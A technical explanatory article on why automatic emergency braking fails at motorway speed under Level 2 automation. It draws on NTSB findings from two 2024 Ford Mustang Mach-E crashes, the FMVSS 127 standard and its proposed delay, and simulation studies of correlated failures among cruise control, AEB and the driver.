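A lower braking threshold would have made little difference there because the car detected the stopped vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. If it had commanded full braking immediately, and the braking force had taken 0.2 seconds to build up, it would still have hit at about 68 mph instead of 72.

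Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-and-camera AEB to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes. It listed high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles among the reasons, and said the limits apply to sensors across the industry, not only its own. If Ford is right, drivers cannot count on AEB to brake for a stopped car on a dark motorway.

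### Why AEB waits

Even when sensing is good, designers tend to hold AEB back until the driver could hardly avoid the collision unaided. Drivers often close in on a slower vehicle just before they pull out to overtake it, so a car that braked hard whenever a collision was 2 or 3 seconds away would interrupt manoeuvres that the driver had under control.

At low speed, waiting costs nothing. To clear a stopped car straight ahead, a driver has to move sideways by roughly the width of a car. Moving 2 metres at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a brisk swerve on a dry road, takes one second. So a driver who is about to steer can leave it until roughly one second before impact. The time needed to stop by braking, by contrast, grows with speed. The table assumes braking at 1 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds:

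| Speed | Time to collision when AEB must act to stop the car | Impact speed if AEB acts 1 second before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.8 s | No impact |
| 43 mph | 1.2 s | 18 mph |
| 50 mph | 1.3 s | 27 mph |
| 62 mph | 1.6 s | 41 mph |
| 75 mph | 1.9 s | 55 mph |

At 25 mph, AEB can stop the car in time even if it starts braking only when the driver no longer has room to swerve. At 75 mph, braking that late slows the car by only 20 mph. To stop the car in time, AEB would have to brake almost a second earlier, when an alert driver could still steer around the obstacle.

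The figures are rough, and real systems use more elaborate rules. Some check whether the next lane is free, or act earlier if a camera shows the driver looking away, as Euro NCAP encourages. But an AEB system that reliably stops a car from motorway speed has to intervene in some situations that the driver would have handled, and an unnecessary stop is more dangerous at that speed.

Waiting to brake makes sense if an alert driver may be about to steer. The case for braking earlier is stronger when Level 2 is on, because a driver who has left the steering to the car for twenty minutes is less likely to steer in time.

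### How the driver can overrule AEB

Most AEB systems let a driver who seems to be dealing with the situation override them. UN Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt the emergency braking, and accepts any deliberate action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on the indicator. Steering sharply can have a similar effect in some cars, partly because hard braking uses tyre grip that the car needs to turn.

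An override lets the driver end a false activation or accelerate out of danger. But the software infers the driver's intention from the pedals and steering wheel, and can get it wrong. A driver who presses the accelerator without having seen the obstacle gives the software much the same input as one who has seen it and decided to accelerate. In many cars, pressing the accelerator also overrides ACC's braking, so one mistaken press can weaken both automatic emergency braking and ACC.

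The cars' records from the two Ford crashes show that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact, so driver override of AEB does not explain the crashes.

A Mach-E driver can switch AEB off completely and keep using BlueCruise. The car's speed-limit function also works with AEB off. A driver who is tired of false alarms can turn off AEB for a long motorway journey and let the car steer the whole way. Keeping AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running, as the NTSB recommends, would prevent this, but it would not have prevented the San Antonio crash, in which AEB was on and did nothing.

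### The speeds that tests cover

For about a decade, three organisations have tested AEB and published ratings: NHTSA, through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Euro NCAP. All three use the same basic situations. The vehicle ahead is stopped, moving slowly, or braking after a period of steady driving. The NTSB compared their top speeds for a stopped vehicle, which appear here with the two legal standards:

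| Test or standard | Top speed with a stopped vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's NCAP, when Ford built the Mach-E | 25 mph for AEB, 45 mph for FCW |
| IIHS, earlier protocol | 25 mph |
| IIHS, April 2025 protocol | 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP | 80 km/h (50 mph) |
| UN Regulation 152 | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| US standard FMVSS 127, not yet compulsory | 62 mph to avoid a collision, about 90 mph to activate |

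UN Regulation 152 requires a car to stop short of a stationary vehicle from speeds up to 40 km/h (25 mph). From 60 km/h (37 mph), the regulation's top speed, the car may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h (22 mph). A car can therefore meet the regulation without showing that its AEB system can stop it from 40 mph.

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the tests of all three rating organisations, yet the NTSB concluded that the failure of its AEB and FCW in the two crashes was "not unexpected". These findings are consistent because a car travelling at 75 mph needs nine times the braking distance it needs at 25 mph, so its sensors have to identify the obstacle from correspondingly further away. A good result at 25 mph shows that the system can recognise a stopped car nearby, but provides very little evidence that it can recognise one 100 metres away in the dark.

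The NTSB did not itself test how current systems perform at night and at motorway speed. It based its conclusion on the limits of the published tests and on what Ford said about its sensors.

Level 2 systems can operate at speeds far above those at which AEB is tested. BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph with the driver's hands off the wheel and up to 113 mph with hands on it. Euro NCAP tests ACC against stopped cars at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), but a good score reflects what ACC does before AEB is needed. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what all of a car's systems can handle together. A carmaker that followed such guidelines would have to lower its automation's maximum speed or improve its AEB.

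Early results from more demanding tests are mixed. In the IIHS tests described earlier, seven of 30 vehicles hit a dummy motorcyclist even at 31 mph. NHTSA (2025) postponed tougher AEB tests for its ratings from the 2026 to the 2027 model year. In the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, conditions present in both Ford crashes.

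### What FMVSS 127 requires

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make AEB standard on nearly all their U.S. vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, including heavy pickups. But carmakers do not yet have to meet a federal standard for how well these systems work.

Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It covers new cars and light trucks, and most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. According to National Law Review, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent. It must also brake automatically for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph and detect them in both daylight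 and darkness.

The 62 mph figure assumes the driver also brakes. In the standard's test with a stopped vehicle, the car must stop by itself from speeds of up to 80 km/h (50 mph). In other runs, at 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph), the test driver brakes after the warning and AEB has to add the remaining force needed to stop. If a Level 2 driver is not watching the road and does not brake, the standard therefore requires a full stop only from speeds of up to 50 mph.

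Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB only has to activate. The standard does not set how early it must do so or how much speed the car must lose before impact. A system that activated half a second before impact and, after a 0.2-second delay, braked at 1 g would meet this requirement. But it would only slow a car from 74 mph to about 67 mph, so the crash would be hardly less severe.

At the speed limit, FMVSS 127 would have required different responses from the cars in the two Ford crashes. The Philadelphia driver was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB points out that at 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have had to avoid the stopped vehicle completely, and two people would not have died. The San Antonio driver was less than 5 mph over a limit of 70 mph. Even at 70 mph, the standard would have required his car to brake but would not have required it to stop.

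### What braking from 146 feet would do

The NTSB used an example to show how much AEB might still achieve above 62 mph. It assumed a car whose AEB is barely able to stop it from 62 mph, braking at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay while the braking force builds up. The car travels 18 feet during the delay and 128 feet while braking, so AEB must act about 146 feet (45 metres) from the obstacle.

If the same car approaches at 74 mph and AEB acts at the same distance with the same force, the car would hit at about 39 mph, according to the NTSB.

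It may seem odd that 12 mph of extra speed leaves 39 mph at impact. The reason is that braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the *square* of the speed:

impact speed = √(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

This simplified formula ignores the slightly longer distance that the faster car covers before its brakes take effect, but its result is close to the NTSB's figure. From 80 mph, the top speed for hands-free BlueCruise, it gives an impact speed of 51 mph. Just above the highest speed from which AEB can stop the car, each extra mile per hour adds a great deal to the impact speed, and the driver has no way to sense what that highest speed is.

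Automatic emergency braking that fails to prevent a collision can still prevent serious or fatal injury by reducing the impact speed. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues (2020), which put the probability of such injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

Those percentages describe crashes in general, whereas the car struck in San Antonio was 25 years old and overturned. A bigger uncertainty is whether AEB would brake at 146 feet at all. At 74 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, so the system has less time to confirm the obstacle than it has at 62 mph, unless it detects the obstacle from farther away. FMVSS 127 does not require it to brake that early above 62 mph, so the NTSB calls the benefit "speculative".

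### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to comply with the 2024 rule, two years longer than it now allows. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule.

Many readers will have concluded that the deadline had already been extended. NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and explained only further down that the timeline "would shift" under a proposed rule. FenderBender, which covers the collision-repair trade, and Land Line, a trucking magazine, both reported that NHTSA had extended the deadline.

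NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the reason is that AEB technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency supports this with its preliminary tests of 2025 models, but the announcement gives no pass rates or speeds, so it is unclear whether most cars narrowly miss the standard or fall far short. Two more years might be enough to close a small gap but not a large one. NHTSA was more hopeful when it proposed the standard in 2023, citing its own 2020 research as evidence that testing at higher speeds was practicable.

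In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA also worries that under the current timeline manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which they then could not legally sell. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and engineers settle a car's sensors and brakes years before it goes on sale.

Manufacturers want the rule changed as well as delayed. In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, and NHTSA left it largely unchanged. The group went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule. According to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story on Boursorama, the group considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic with available technology. Its president,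 John Bozzella, welcomed the proposed delay but argued that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake erratically, and that carmakers might withdraw some models.

The timing of emergency braking partly supports his argument. A car that stops itself from high speed has to start braking while the driver can still steer away, so a stricter standard does push designers towards more unwanted braking. How much more depends on how good the sensors are, and in their prediction the manufacturers assume that the sensors will not improve enough by the deadline.

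In comments to regulators, some lorry drivers have complained of false activations, reporting that shadows from an overpass or guardrails on a bend had set off the brakes. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation is still open. These cases show how serious a false activation can be, but not how often a compliant car would brake for nothing, because lorries differ from cars in weight, sensors and braking. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and its dangers as part of the proposal.

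Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule already gave the industry more than five years to comply. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, opposes any weakening of the requirements and finds it inconsistent that the Department of Transportation is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

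Its point that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB is weaker than it sounds, because the dispute is about stopping from 62 mph, not about having AEB. The comparison with driverless cars is also inconclusive, because many of them carry more sensors, and more expensive ones, than an ordinary family car. The comparison does suggest that cost is part of what manufacturers mean when they call the requirement impractical.

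In 2024, NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It estimated a cost of $354 million a year and net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. By that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to at least 720 more deaths. The actual number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems ahead of the deadline, as they did when they fitted AEB without a mandate, or if NHTSA is right that many could not have met the 2029 date anyway.

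## When the safeguards fail for the same reason

ACC, the driver and AEB all miss some hazards. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that they miss different ones, so that the driver or AEB usually catches what ACC misses.

### Independence and common-cause failure

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both miss a hazard is then the product of their separate chances. If each misses 1 hazard in 100, both miss 1 in 10,000.

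In a common-cause failure, two safeguards fail together for the same reason. If the first safeguard misses 1 case in 100, and everything that defeats it also defeats the second, the two together still miss 1 case in 100, so the second adds nothing.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the link as a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. For two safeguards that each miss a small share *p* of cases:

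P(both miss) ≈ *ρ* × *p* + *p*²

| Correlation | Cases both miss, if each misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 165 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of hazards that get past both.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between failures in pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 for those trained on different ones. Using different network designs barely changed it. Training the networks to fail on different images could remove the correlation but made each network less accurate. These are toy tasks, and a camera and a radar differ more than two image classifiers do, but separately built systems may still fail on the same cases.

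Two safeguards that share no parts can also fail together because the same conditions are difficult for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of encounters with stopped vehicles happen in the dark, and that each safeguard misses 0.1% of the vehicles by day and 9.1% in the dark, or 1 in 100 overall. Even if their failures are unrelated within each condition, they both miss the same vehicle in about 1 encounter in 1,200. That is about eight times the rate of 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the averages.

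Independence would also make testing much easier, because testers could test each safeguard separately and multiply the miss rates. They need about 300 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one safeguard misses fewer than 1 case in 100, but about 30,000 to show directly that a pair misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between the safeguards is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly.

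### What ACC, AEB and the driver have in common

| Shared cause | ACC | AEB | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same radar and camera | Misses or misplaces a vehicle | Is likely to make the same mistake | May get no collision warning |
| Darkness | Camera may see little but lights | Camera may not confirm what radar has detected | Sees an unlit vehicle late |
| High speed | Must recognise a stopped car from further away, or ignores it by design | Has less time to confirm the hazard | Has less time to respond |
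| Trust in the car | No direct effect | No direct effect | Looks away more, or waits for the car to brake |

Using several sensors does not always prevent a shared failure. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), methods for combining sensor data often assume that the sensors deteriorate independently. That assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. It can be wrong when a calibration fault puts objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally, or when software freezes or delays the data before it is combined.

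Emergency braking also depends on how the system combines its sensors' readings. In the Mach-E, either sensor can prevent braking by failing to detect the car, as the camera probably did in Philadelphia.

High speed makes the task harder for all three safeguards at once. Driver trust works differently because it grows when ACC succeeds. Suppose a carmaker improves ACC so that it misses 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. If drivers then become complacent and fail to catch 1 miss in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the number of uncaught misses falls by only half. It would have fallen by nine-tenths if drivers had stayed as attentive as before.

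### Testing the safeguards together

Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of safeguard in simulation. A car running openpilot at 50 mph approached slower traffic from 60 or 230 metres away, on a dry road in clear morning light. There were six scenarios:

- The vehicle ahead held 30 mph.
- It sped up from 30 to 40 mph.
- It slowed from 40 to 30 mph.
- It braked suddenly from 30 mph to a stop.
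- Another vehicle cut in.
- The nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lanes, revealing the other, which was also moving at 30 mph.

The researchers injected errors into the output of openpilot's perception software, affecting the distance to the vehicle ahead, the curvature of the lane, or both. With ten repetitions, this gave 360 runs for each combination of safeguards, or 120 for each type of error. Without safeguards, every run with an error ended in an accident, meaning the car hit the vehicle ahead, left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside.

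The simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a trigger, such as a collision warning or unexpected acceleration. AEB used either the corrupted data or accurate data from a sensor of its own. The command checks blocked acceleration or braking beyond openpilot's limits. The table gives the share of accidents prevented:

| Safeguards | Distance errors | Curvature errors | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
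| Driver alone | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| AEB alone, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| AEB alone, own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver and command checks | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

When the distance data was corrupted, AEB prevented every accident if it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five if it used the corrupted data. The braking rule was the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the data.

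The driver also braked less often when AEB used the corrupted data. With all the safeguards active, the driver braked in 43% of these distance-error runs, compared with 93% when AEB had its own sensor. The collision warning probably explains much of this difference. It comes from the same system as AEB, so a driver who relies on it is not a fully separate safeguard.

All the safeguards also depend on the same tyres gripping the road. When the researchers reduced the road's grip by 75%, the driver, command checks and AEB working from corrupted data together prevented 18% of accidents caused by curvature errors, down from 47%. For distance errors, the figure fell only from 51% to 43%.

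### When AEB and the driver conflict

When both distance and curvature were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but adding AEB and the command checks reduced this to about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the simulation giving AEB the highest priority. Most of these accidents involved the car leaving its lane, which the driver could correct by steering, but AEB overrode the driver.

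Their results do not fully support this explanation. The driver and command checks without AEB prevented only 38.33%, so the drop appeared before the researchers added AEB, which raised the figure again. Nearly all the extra accidents involved leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. The command checks had the lowest priority and made little difference under either error alone, so it is unclear why they would do so much harm here.

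Giving AEB priority over the driver can still cause trouble on the road, because it may interfere with a driver who has a better plan, such as steering into an empty lane. UN Regulation 152 requires that the driver have priority, which means a driver's mistake can cancel braking that the car needs. The simulation's order of priority does not match that of cars approved under the regulation.

### How much a faster driver helps

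Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with reaction times from 1 to 3.5 seconds:

| Reaction time | Distance errors | Curvature errors | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

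Quick reactions helped most with curvature errors, which can take a car out of its lane within moments. With distance errors, even a driver who reacted in 1 second did not prevent almost half of the accidents, so reaction time was not the only problem.

Some triggers, such as a gap of less than a vehicle's length, came too late to be useful. If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 mph, a 4.5-metre gap disappears in half a second, before even the fastest simulated driver could respond. An attentive human would normally be worried long before the gap became that small.

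### What the simulation can't establish

The 40% is not an estimate of how often real drivers would succeed. The simulated driver always responds to a trigger after a fixed delay, while a real driver may be asleep or looking at a phone. The simulated driver also ignores anything outside its list of triggers, such as brake lights further ahead, which a real driver might notice.

The simulated AEB also brakes unusually early. It applies 90% of its braking force when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, which is 5.9 seconds at 50 mph. A car braking at 1 g from that speed can stop short of a stationary vehicle if it starts when the time to collision is about 1.1 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 30 mph, the simulated AEB would begin braking 53 metres behind it, although the car needs only about 4 metres of that gap to slow to 30 mph.

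Production systems generally wait much longer to brake, and AEB this cautious would probably be intolerable on the road. In Chen and colleagues' runs without injected errors, the average minimum time to collision was below 5.9 seconds in all six scenarios. The threshold falls as the car slows, so AEB would not necessarily have braked in all of them, but it might often have intervened while ACC was handling the situation. The 100% result shows what AEB can do with accurate data but does not predict how a production system would perform.

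One row of the published results is also inconsistent. For the driver alone with distance errors, it lists forward collisions in 51.17% of runs, other accidents in 0.83% and prevention in 40%, which add up to only 92%. The 51.17% is most likely a misprint for 59.17%, which would be 71 of the 120 runs and bring the total to 100%. The 40% is probably correct, because it also appears in the reaction-time results.

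### A second test of shared data

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, ran a similar experiment with an older version of openpilot. The car travelled at 60 mph towards a vehicle moving at 35 to 50 mph, and its software overestimated the distance. Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. With the driver and command checks active, the results depended on AEB's data:

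| AEB | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|
| Off | 17.4% |
| On, sharing the corrupted camera data | 17.4% |
| On, with its own camera | 51.3% |

AEB that used the same corrupted data was no better than no AEB. The driver did little to compensate, even though the researchers assumed a very alert driver who noticed any trigger at once and acted 2.5 seconds later.

AEB with its own camera intervened in every run but still failed in almost half of them. Zhou and colleagues say the gradual change in the car's motion delayed the intervention and left too little time. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their braking formula, under which AEB starts braking 9.6 seconds before impact at 60 mph. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat Chen and colleagues' 100% as typical.

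Zhou and colleagues also added a simulated radar and fused its data with the camera's. Fusion reduced the distance error but did not prevent the collisions. The fused distance is a weighted combination of the two measurements, so a badly wrong camera reading still distorts it. A radar that can trigger AEB by itself is a different safeguard from one whose measurements reach ACC and AEB only after fusion.

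In both studies, the researchers set up AEB's own sensor to be unaffected by the errors. Real sensors share the same road, weather and light. A second camera would have helped in these simulations, but on a dark road it might miss the same unlit car as the first. The correlation between real ACC and AEB failures is therefore probably between those in the two set-ups.

### Fallback braking

Some researchers want the car to become more cautious when its data look unreliable. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated ACC and AEB that shared data from a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Their AEB braked at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, much later than Chen and colleagues' AEB.

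When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision. After it reappeared, AEB treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. Slowing the car whenever detection became unstable cut collisions to 9.4%, but journeys took 6.8% longer. This fallback triggers only on a sign of instability, such as a vehicle flickering in and out of the data. If the sensors never detect a stopped car, the data may look stable and the fallback may not trigger.

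*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) proposes a monitor that makes the car brake, and keep braking, once it detects corrupted speed data. The paper proves that this prevents a collision under certain assumptions, including that the monitor is always right and the vehicle ahead keeps moving. The proof divides ACC's safe gap into a reaction distance and a braking distance. If the monitor detects the corruption within the reaction time, the full braking distance remains.

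In their simulations, the benefit rose sharply once the monitor's accuracy passed about 95%. Even 95% may be too low for everyday use. A monitor that was right 99% of the time would still be wrong 36 times an hour if it made one judgement a second. If even a few of those mistakes were false alarms, the car would keep stopping for no reason.

Another approach gives the backup its own perception software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a fallback that uses simpler algorithms without AI, so that it can keep working in scenes unlike the main system's training data. This addresses unfamiliar shapes, but separate software cannot detect a vehicle that is missing from the sensor data it receives.

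*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system with its own lidar, its own computer and the power to brake. It monitors the area the car is about to drive through. In simulations, it ordered braking in 99.95% of avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead. It missed 24.2% of avoidable collisions with small targets crossing the car's path, and braked in 1.12% of the crossings that would not have led to a collision.

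Pan and colleagues accept the missed crossings to keep false alarms rare, because they expect the main system to deal with most crossings first. The backup therefore relies on the main system usually working. It also gets the planned path from that system, so an error in the path could make it monitor the wrong area. The simulations covered only 3 to 30 km/h (2 to 19 mph), so they do not show whether the design would work at motorway speed.

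### Should AEB have its own sensors?

The case for separate sensors is strongest when the sensors have different weaknesses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give radar and cameras as an example. Bad weather affects a camera but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause radar errors but are unlikely to affect a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but they may cause a camera to miss an object and a lidar to detect one that isn't there.

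*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against fusing all sensor data into a single model of the road. The sensors in such a system overlap but aren't independent, because the system works properly only if all of them do. The alternative is to build separate sensing channels, each able to support safe driving without the other.

Chen and colleagues note that some cars already have separate sensors for AEB, while others switch AEB off when the driver-assistance system is active. Zhou and colleagues add that some models lose their factory AEB when an owner installs openpilot. For those cars, keeping AEB matters more than which sensors it uses.

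The main argument against separation is false braking. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of stopped vehicles and mistakes 1 harmless object in 1,000 for a hazard. If all these errors are independent, the rule for braking makes a large difference:

| Rule for braking | Stopped vehicles missed | Harmless objects that trigger braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either can brake | 1% | About 2 in 1,000 |
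| Two sensors, both must agree | 19% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2.8% | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two sensors whose errors are independent, designers can reduce either misses or false braking, but not both. Ford chose to reduce false braking. A third sensor reduces both, but it adds cost, and the improvement is smaller if the sensors' errors are correlated.

Complete separation also wastes useful information. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer could brake independently of the main AI system. When it also used the main system's lane information, it made far fewer emergency stops in simulation, because it could tell that some falsely detected obstacles were outside the car's lane. In many of those cases, releasing the accelerator was enough. But sharing the lane information means that an error in it can affect both systems.

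Which failures separation can prevent depends on the sensor. A second camera protects against a fault in the first but helps little in darkness. A radar reserved for AEB works at night but has trouble telling a stopped car from a road sign. Lidar also works in the dark and measures an object's position and shape more precisely than a typical car radar, but Zhou and colleagues consider it too expensive for Level 2 cars.

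## Crashes in which neither the driver nor the brakes responded

In a simulation, researchers know exactly which measurement they corrupted, but after a real crash, investigators have to infer what happened from the data the car saved. Of the two Mustang Mach-Es that hit stopped vehicles in early 2024, the one in San Antonio saved a good deal of data about the driver but almost none about the sensors. The one in Philadelphia also saved two seconds of sensor data.

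### San Antonio: a stopped car in plain view

The driver in the San Antonio crash was on his way home to Houston. He had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Police saw no sign that he was drunk, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." But the Honda probably had at least one light on. A filament in one of its rear bulbs had stretched, which happens when a hot filament is jolted, so a brake or parking light was on at impact. Police video taken afterwards shows a hazard light flashing.

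Rear lights look much the same on a moving car as on a parked one, and few drivers on a nearly empty motorway expect a car to be stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB thinks the main clue would have been looming, the growth in the Honda's apparent size. An object looks twice as big each time the distance to it halves. Starting 12 seconds before impact, the Honda's apparent size doubled in 6 seconds and doubled again in the next 3, which someone watching steadily could have noticed. When the driver looked at the road for 0.4 seconds, starting 3.6 seconds before impact, it grew by only about an eighth.

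Another driver, ahead of the Ford, did notice the Honda in time. She too remembered no lights on it. She was travelling at 65 to 70 mph by her own estimate, and she changed lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. Because of that delay, the NTSB concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her and that the crash was not a cut-out.

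Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment, and he may have been unconscious.

It is also unclear at which step AEB failed. It was switched on but requested no braking. The module that should have saved the forward camera's images and the sensor readings saved nothing from the crash, and Ford suggested that it had lost power. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or detected it with too little confidence to trigger braking. ACC's lack of response is easier to explain, because the car was travelling fast enough for Ford's 65 mph rule to apply.

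### Philadelphia: a shorter view, taken too fast

A week later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out, both died.

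The road curved gently to the right over a slight crest, which limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet (160 metres). The limit was 45 mph because of roadworks. With the response time and braking assumed earlier for an attentive driver, the Ford's speed makes a large difference:

| | At 71 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first possible sight to impact | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Distance needed to respond and stop | 120 m | 59 m |
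| Time left to notice that the car is stopped | About 1.3 s | About 5 s |

The Ford driver may have had less than 1.3 seconds to respond. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars shortly before the crash, lost control and hit the barriers. Until it swerved, it may have blocked the Ford driver's view. This crash may therefore have been a cut-out, but the NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes.

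The driver was in poor condition to react in whatever time she had. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood, which is equivalent to about 0.105 in whole blood (dividing by 1.2). The body removes roughly 0.01 to 0.025 an hour, so the NTSB estimated that her level was 0.14 to 0.19 when she crashed. Pennsylvania law presumes impairment at 0.08. A separate test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, so the result is of little use in judging its effect on her driving.

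The car alerted the driver to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later it recorded that she was looking at it. During the last five seconds, she was probably looking at a phone that the driver monitor failed to detect.

### What the Philadelphia sensors recorded

Five times a second, the car saved the estimate of the vehicle ahead that sensor fusion had produced:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to sensor fusion |
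|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead, 15 to 16 feet to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead |

The moving vehicle was almost certainly the Genesis. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 209 feet from the stopped Elantra, so the fusion system was tracking a car just beyond the Elantra, in the next lane, while recording nothing about the Elantra itself.

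For the next second, the system recorded no vehicle ahead, which means it had found none within 492 feet. The Elantra was between about 170 and 60 feet away. The module saves data only on the vehicle that the system has selected as the one ahead, so the radar may have picked up an echo from the Elantra that the software discarded.

When the Elantra finally appeared in the data, the system gave it a confidence level of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB requires level 5. The level was still 0 at impact. The forward camera's software did not recognise the hazard, although it was in view. The camera's separate record shows no threat detected at any point and no sign of a blockage, but a low-resolution image the camera saved 1 second before impact shows the car, with what looks like a person beside it.

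FCW requested its warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to use.

The speed record also shows that the Ford slowed very slightly, to 70.7 mph, and then sped up to 72.3 mph over the last 1.2 seconds, although the driver was not pressing the accelerator. ACC may have been returning to its set speed after the Genesis left the lane, as it would if it detected no vehicle ahead. The change is too small to be sure, and it made little difference to the impact.

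### Where each safeguard stopped working

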